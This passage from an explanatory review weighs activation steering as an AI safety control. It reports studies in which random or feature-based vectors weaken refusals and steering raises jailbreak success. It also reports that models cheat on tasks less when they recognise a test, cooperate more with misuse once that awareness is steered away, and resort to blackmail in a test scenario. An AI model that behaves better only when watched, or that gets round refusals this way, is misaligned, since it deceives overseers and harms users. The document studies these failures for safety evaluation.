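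The results on unfamiliar inputs are mixed. Wang and colleagues built vectors from one safety dataset and tested Llama 3 8B on malicious prompts from another. Safe answers rose from 74% without steering to 79% with fixed directions, 79% with the closest direction and 85% with the nearest cluster. Applying a single autoencoder feature to every input raised the rate to 92%.

### The remedies compared

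The remedies address different causes, and no experiment covered here combined them all. The table's last column shows whether researchers tested each remedy on inputs unlike those used to build it.

| Remedy | Supposed cause of failure | Result | Tested on unfamiliar inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set angle and length separately | Uneven dose, and too much weight on later layers' updates | Fixed length helps small turns; extra length reduces damage from large ones | Side effects only |
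| Gate the strength | The vector acts on inputs that don't need it | Less damage to unrelated tasks at equal toxicity | Yes, on toxic prompts from another dataset |
| Correct the push at each layer | Later layers partly undo the push | Small gains, with unclear results for toxicity | No |
| Choose directions by measured effects | Side effects that many vectors share | Better average scores on nine topics; exact cancellation did worse | Barely, with two short openings |
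| Use better training examples | Spurious properties in the vector | At equal length, 3% to 69% of answers were degenerate | Yes, on separate safety benchmarks |
| Read activations before the behaviour and subtract a matching ending | Irrelevant content in the vector | More answers that showed the behaviour and stayed readable | Partly, on general questions unrelated to the target |
| Choose a direction for each input | One direction doesn't suit every input | More truthful and informative answers on average | Yes, for toxicity; one of two versions beat fixed directions |

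## Can steering be relied on as a safety control?

Developers have used steering to adjust how readily a model refuses, to suppress unwanted traits, to make a model behave during a test as it would in ordinary use, and, briefly, to limit what people could do with a commercial product. A safety control has to work on untested inputs, including ones chosen to defeat it. Another problem is that steering can weaken refusals even when the vector is unrelated to refusal.

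### Suppressing traits and limiting help

Training a model on bad data, such as wrong answers to mathematics questions, can make it malicious, sycophantic and prone to making things up. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that steering against the vector for such a trait after training reversed the change in character but made the model less capable. The researchers then tried steering towards the bad trait during training, so that training would move the weights less in that direction. The finished model runs without an injected vector that could interfere with its answers.

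In June 2026, Anthropic announced steering as a safeguard for its product Claude Fable 5. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a set of notes on the model's documentation, Anthropic planned to limit the model's help with developing frontier language models by changing prompts, adding steering vectors or lightly fine-tuning the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and would not tell those users. Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

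The aim in this case was to make the model less useful, so damage to its abilities mattered less than usual. But a user whose harmless request triggered the safeguard by mistake would have received a worse answer without knowing why.

### Steering against test awareness

Models increasingly recognise when researchers are testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence connected test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without that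 statement and 53% with it.

If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the test overestimates its safety. Anthropic has therefore steered several models to reduce their awareness of being tested, then repeated its tests. It reports such results in system cards, such as the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describe a model's safety evaluations.

The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 with sparse-autoencoder features and with vectors from contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of a scenario as fictional or real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the steered model mentioned being tested less often and that its rate of misaligned answers sometimes rose. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, one vector stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing the rate of misaligned answers, while another raised that rate from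 zero to 8%. These results don't show which vector brought the model closer to its behaviour in real use.

The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that steering against test awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggests that the model may be less safe in real use than it appears in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, which would also protect it in real use. Mowshowitz remarks that this should be easy to check. One way would be to measure whether the same representation is active during real attempts at misuse.

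Notes on the Mythos Preview card in *Evaluation Awareness* similarly report that steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. For the newest model, Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes behaviour.

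We would also expect a vector that simply interferes with refusal to increase cooperation with misuse. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare the vector's effect with that of unrelated vectors of the same length. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated Anthropic's approach on an open model, GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. According to a second-hand account from gentic.news, unrelated control vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as vectors for test awareness did. If so, a change in behaviour under steering is poor evidence that test awareness was masking how the model would otherwise behave.

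Researchers can check the method more directly on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model omit them during tests too. This is good evidence that the method can work, though a habit that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one that arose during normal training.

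Results for other models vary. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness significantly changed safety behaviour, but the effect differed between open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews similarly mixed evidence about awareness that models express in words. In one study, this expressed awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while in another it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

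### Random vectors can weaken refusal

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering weakens refusal even when nobody intends it to. Steered models answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and another model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Incoherent answers counted as safe, so they can't have inflated the share judged unsafe.

Across 1,000 random vectors, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 17% of the time at a relative strength ρ of 2, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 10% of the time at a ρ of 1.5. Across 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 11%. The experiments used different models and layers, so these figures don't show whether features are more harmful than random vectors. In a comparison that used the same model, layer and strength and a single harmful request, features produced unsafe answers 2 to 4 percentage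 points more often than random vectors did.

These injections are strong enough to obscure much of the prompt, including the evidence that a request is harmful. Bodin and colleagues found that a random direction barely changed compliance in another model, which is compatible with these results if their injections were weaker relative to that model's activations.

Many of the features with the largest effect had harmless meanings. The most damaging one, labelled "brand identity", led to unsafe answers on 49 of the 100 requests. A reviewer who read only the labels would have had no reason to reject it.

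Korznikov and colleagues stress that a feature's success on one category of request barely predicts its success on another, but the features do differ in their overall effect. If every feature had the same 11% chance of succeeding on every request, about 989 of the 1,000 would succeed on at least five requests, but only 668 did. With equal chances, it would also be practically impossible for a feature to succeed on 49 requests. Some of the low counts may come from features that made the text incoherent, since the judge counted those answers as safe.

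### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a property that predicts which vectors weaken refusal. They took difference-of-means vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them to six models at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave the models the JailbreakBench requests either as written or inside one of two simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

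On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With the jailbreaks, some vectors raised that share by more than 30 points. Across all the tests, the changes ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase. A behaviour's name was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected safety. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made models safer.

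The cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better guide. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Steering made unsafe answers more common when the vector pointed against this direction and rarer when it pointed along it. To test whether the overlap was the cause, the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and measured how much its effects shrank.

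| Model | Variation explained by overlap (R²) | Reduction in effect after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.02 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.85 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.91 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.88 | 19% |

The two columns don't fit together well. If overlap with this one direction caused 88% of the variation, removing it should leave about 35% (the square root of 0.12) of the typical effect. That would be a reduction of roughly 65%, but the measured reduction was 19%.

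Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction may also be partly a marker for some other property that makes the vector harmful. Judging by the reported p-values, each regression seems to use only about nine vectors. Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing it doesn't make a vector safe.

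Vectors that increase refusal have a drawback too. One vector that pointed along the refusal direction also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Safe on plain requests, less safe under attack

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied a common practical use of steering, which is to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

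- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: it still refuses requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity: it still refuses them when the prompt contains a jailbreak.

They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for one of these methods, difference of means, before and after steering. Each safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

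| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering made every model less safe under jailbreaks, though fluency and benchmark scores mostly held up. A developer who tested only fluency, benchmarks and plain harmful requests could miss this loss of safety.

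The training examples for these vectors already included refusals of harmful requests, as a precaution to keep the vectors from pushing against those refusals. Results without this precaution were similar. Another method made the steering direction perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. This agrees with the finding that removing overlap with one refusal direction leaves most of the effect.

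Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activation for a harmful request towards the region for harmless ones. A vector that makes the model comply with requests in that region then also makes it comply with the jailbroken request. Goyal and Daumé looked mainly at the two directions in which activations varied most, so they may have missed other differences between jailbroken and harmless requests.

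The contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks comes partly from the model's safety score before steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, if we treat the safety scores as probabilities, steering lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by about 0.9 on plain requests and 1.2 under jailbreaks. These shifts are fairly similar, but the score fell only 4 points on plain requests, because it started near 100%, and 28 points under jailbreaks. Llama 3.2 3B shows the same pattern. In Gemma, steering raised safety on plain requests and lowered it under jailbreaks, so the starting score can't fully explain the contrast.

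A model can therefore score high on plain requests even after losing much of its safety margin. Measuring the change in log-odds, or testing on requests that the model only just refuses, would reveal the loss sooner.

### Which of these effects does interference predict?

If interference is random, a strong enough vector should sometimes make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Suppose refusal depends on one reader, and random vectors change its input by amounts that follow a normal distribution centered on zero. About half of the vectors would then strengthen refusal. But a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request can't refuse many more, so only the vectors that weaken refusal would noticeably change how often it refuses.

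Under these assumptions, a 17% failure rate means the reader's usual signal is about 0.95 standard deviations above its threshold. Halving the vector's strength would double this margin to 1.9 and reduce the failure rate to about 3%. Random interference should therefore be a small problem at low strength, unless a jailbreak has already removed most of the margin.

Chance overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain the large effects of ordinary steering vectors. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the regression on overlap predicts an increase of about 19 points in unsafe answers per unit of strength for a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.1. A random vector in that model's 5,120 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.014, positive or negative, for which the same regression predicts a change of less than 3 points per unit of strength. Large, repeatable shifts need structured overlap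 between the behaviour and refusal.

Some side effects may occur without interference between features. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors for compliance or for answering in JSON, a data format, made jailbreaks more successful and made the model less likely to begin with a typical refusal. An answer in JSON opens with a bracket, so a vector that makes an opening bracket more likely makes an opening apology less likely. Because this follows from the vector's intended effect, a version with less interference could have the same side effect.

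### Why an average gives no guarantee against chosen inputs

The interference estimates assume that the vector is unrelated to the reader and to the prompt, and an attacker looks for cases where that assumption fails. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically affects a given reader only 1/64 as strongly as a vector of the same length aligned with it. The average effect of random vectors is therefore almost no guide to the effect of the worst vector of that length.

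Korznikov and colleagues selected steering vectors for their effect on a single harmful request. On average across models, these vectors raised compliance with other harmful requests to about four times the rate with random vectors. In Falcon 3 7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%.

Most users can choose the prompt but not the steering vector. Suppose a steered model fails on one harmful prompt in 1,000. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated harmful prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and someone who learns from each attempt will usually need fewer. A low average failure rate may be enough to protect against accidents, but protecting against attackers requires a bound on the worst case or tests by people who are trying to break the system.

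### One strength for every input

Even without an attacker, a fixed steering strength can fail when inputs change. Suppose each input has a minimum strength, below which steering doesn't produce the intended behaviour, and a maximum strength, above which steering damages the answer. In this invented example, the minimum and maximum are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On familiar inputs, the minimum averages 3 and the maximum averages 6.

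A fixed strength of 4.5 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean strength needed to steer and 1.5 below the mean strength at which damage begins. It is strong enough for 93.3% of inputs and harmless for 93.3%, so it works without damage on 0.933², or 87%, of inputs.

Suppose that on unfamiliar inputs the mean strength needed to steer shifts to 4.5 and the mean strength at which damage starts shifts to 5. The same steering strength is then enough for only 50% of inputs and harmless for 69%, so it works without damage on 35%.

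| | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 4.5 works without damage | 87% | 35% |
| Best single strength works without damage | 87% | 36% |
| Some strength would work for the input | 98% | 64% |

Retuning the strength on unfamiliar inputs raises the success rate by only about one percentage point, even at the best single value, 4.75. Choosing the right strength for each input would raise it to 64%. No strength works for the other 36% of inputs, so they need a better vector or a different control.

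These results depend on the assumption that the two doses vary independently. If they always rise and fall together, for example because some activations are longer than others, the fixed strength works on 87% of familiar inputs and only 19% of unfamiliar ones. But every input then has a suitable strength, and one could reach it by setting the relative strength ρ instead of α.

### What a safety case would have to show

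A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form, dividing its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims. It acknowledges that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that such claims can't be stronger than the tests behind them. For a steered model, the experiments above suggest four kinds of test.

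The first is a test on inputs that were not used to build the vector or choose its strength. These should include jailbreaks, long conversations and any tasks the model will perform in use. Even if a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 requests, its failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure, and that result still applies only to requests of the same kind.

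Developers also need to test a range of strengths around the one they plan to use, and to report those strengths as relative strength. A result at one setting doesn't show how close that setting is to the edge of the steering window. In the fixed-strength example, a developer who saw only the 87% success rate would not know that a modest shift in the inputs could remove most of it.

Comparing a steering vector with control vectors shows whether its effect comes from its meaning or from the disturbance that any vector causes. The controls should have the same length as the real vector and be added at the same layers. One control is not enough, because random vectors differ in their effects. With 19 random controls, the real vector would have the largest effect by chance one time in 20. The GLM-5 result suggests also including vectors for unrelated concepts, which may disturb a model more than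 random ones do.

Finally, researchers need to score refusal and coherence on the same answers. If 85% of answers to harmful requests are safe and 85% are coherent, the share that are both could be from 70% to 85%. A test that recorded only harm would have counted the incoherent text in the Qwen3.5-27B sweep as an improvement. Scoring answers to harmless requests in the same way would show whether a safer model has merely started refusing everything.

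### Steering as one layer among several

These tests set a high standard for steering as the only safeguard, but it could still be useful as one of several without meeting that standard. It takes little compute, developers can remove it immediately, and it may catch some failures that other safeguards miss. Gating can also limit it to the inputs that need it. The gains may be modest, though, as they were when Stickland and colleagues steered Llama 2 against prefill attacks.

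An extra layer helps only if it doesn't weaken the others. Suppose a classifier independently blocks 90% of the harmful answers that Llama 3.1 8B gives. If we treat Goyal and Daumé's safety scores as probabilities, steering the model to refuse less raises the share of harmful requests that get past both layers from 0.3% to 0.7%. Under jailbreaks, it rises from 4.5% to 7.3%. The real figures could be worse, because a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the classifier.

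Steering is better suited to finding hidden misbehaviour than to showing that a model is safe. A vector that works only some of the time can still be valuable in a test, because researchers can investigate whatever it reveals. A test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because the vector may have failed to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, or the model may have partly corrected for the steering while it wrote.

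Steering failures are harder to notice in a deployed product. A user can see a refusal or a switch to another model, as with the safeguard that replaced hidden steering in Fable 5, but can't easily tell when steering has made an answer slightly worse. Developers therefore need to record when steering was active and regularly compare steered answers with unsteered ones.
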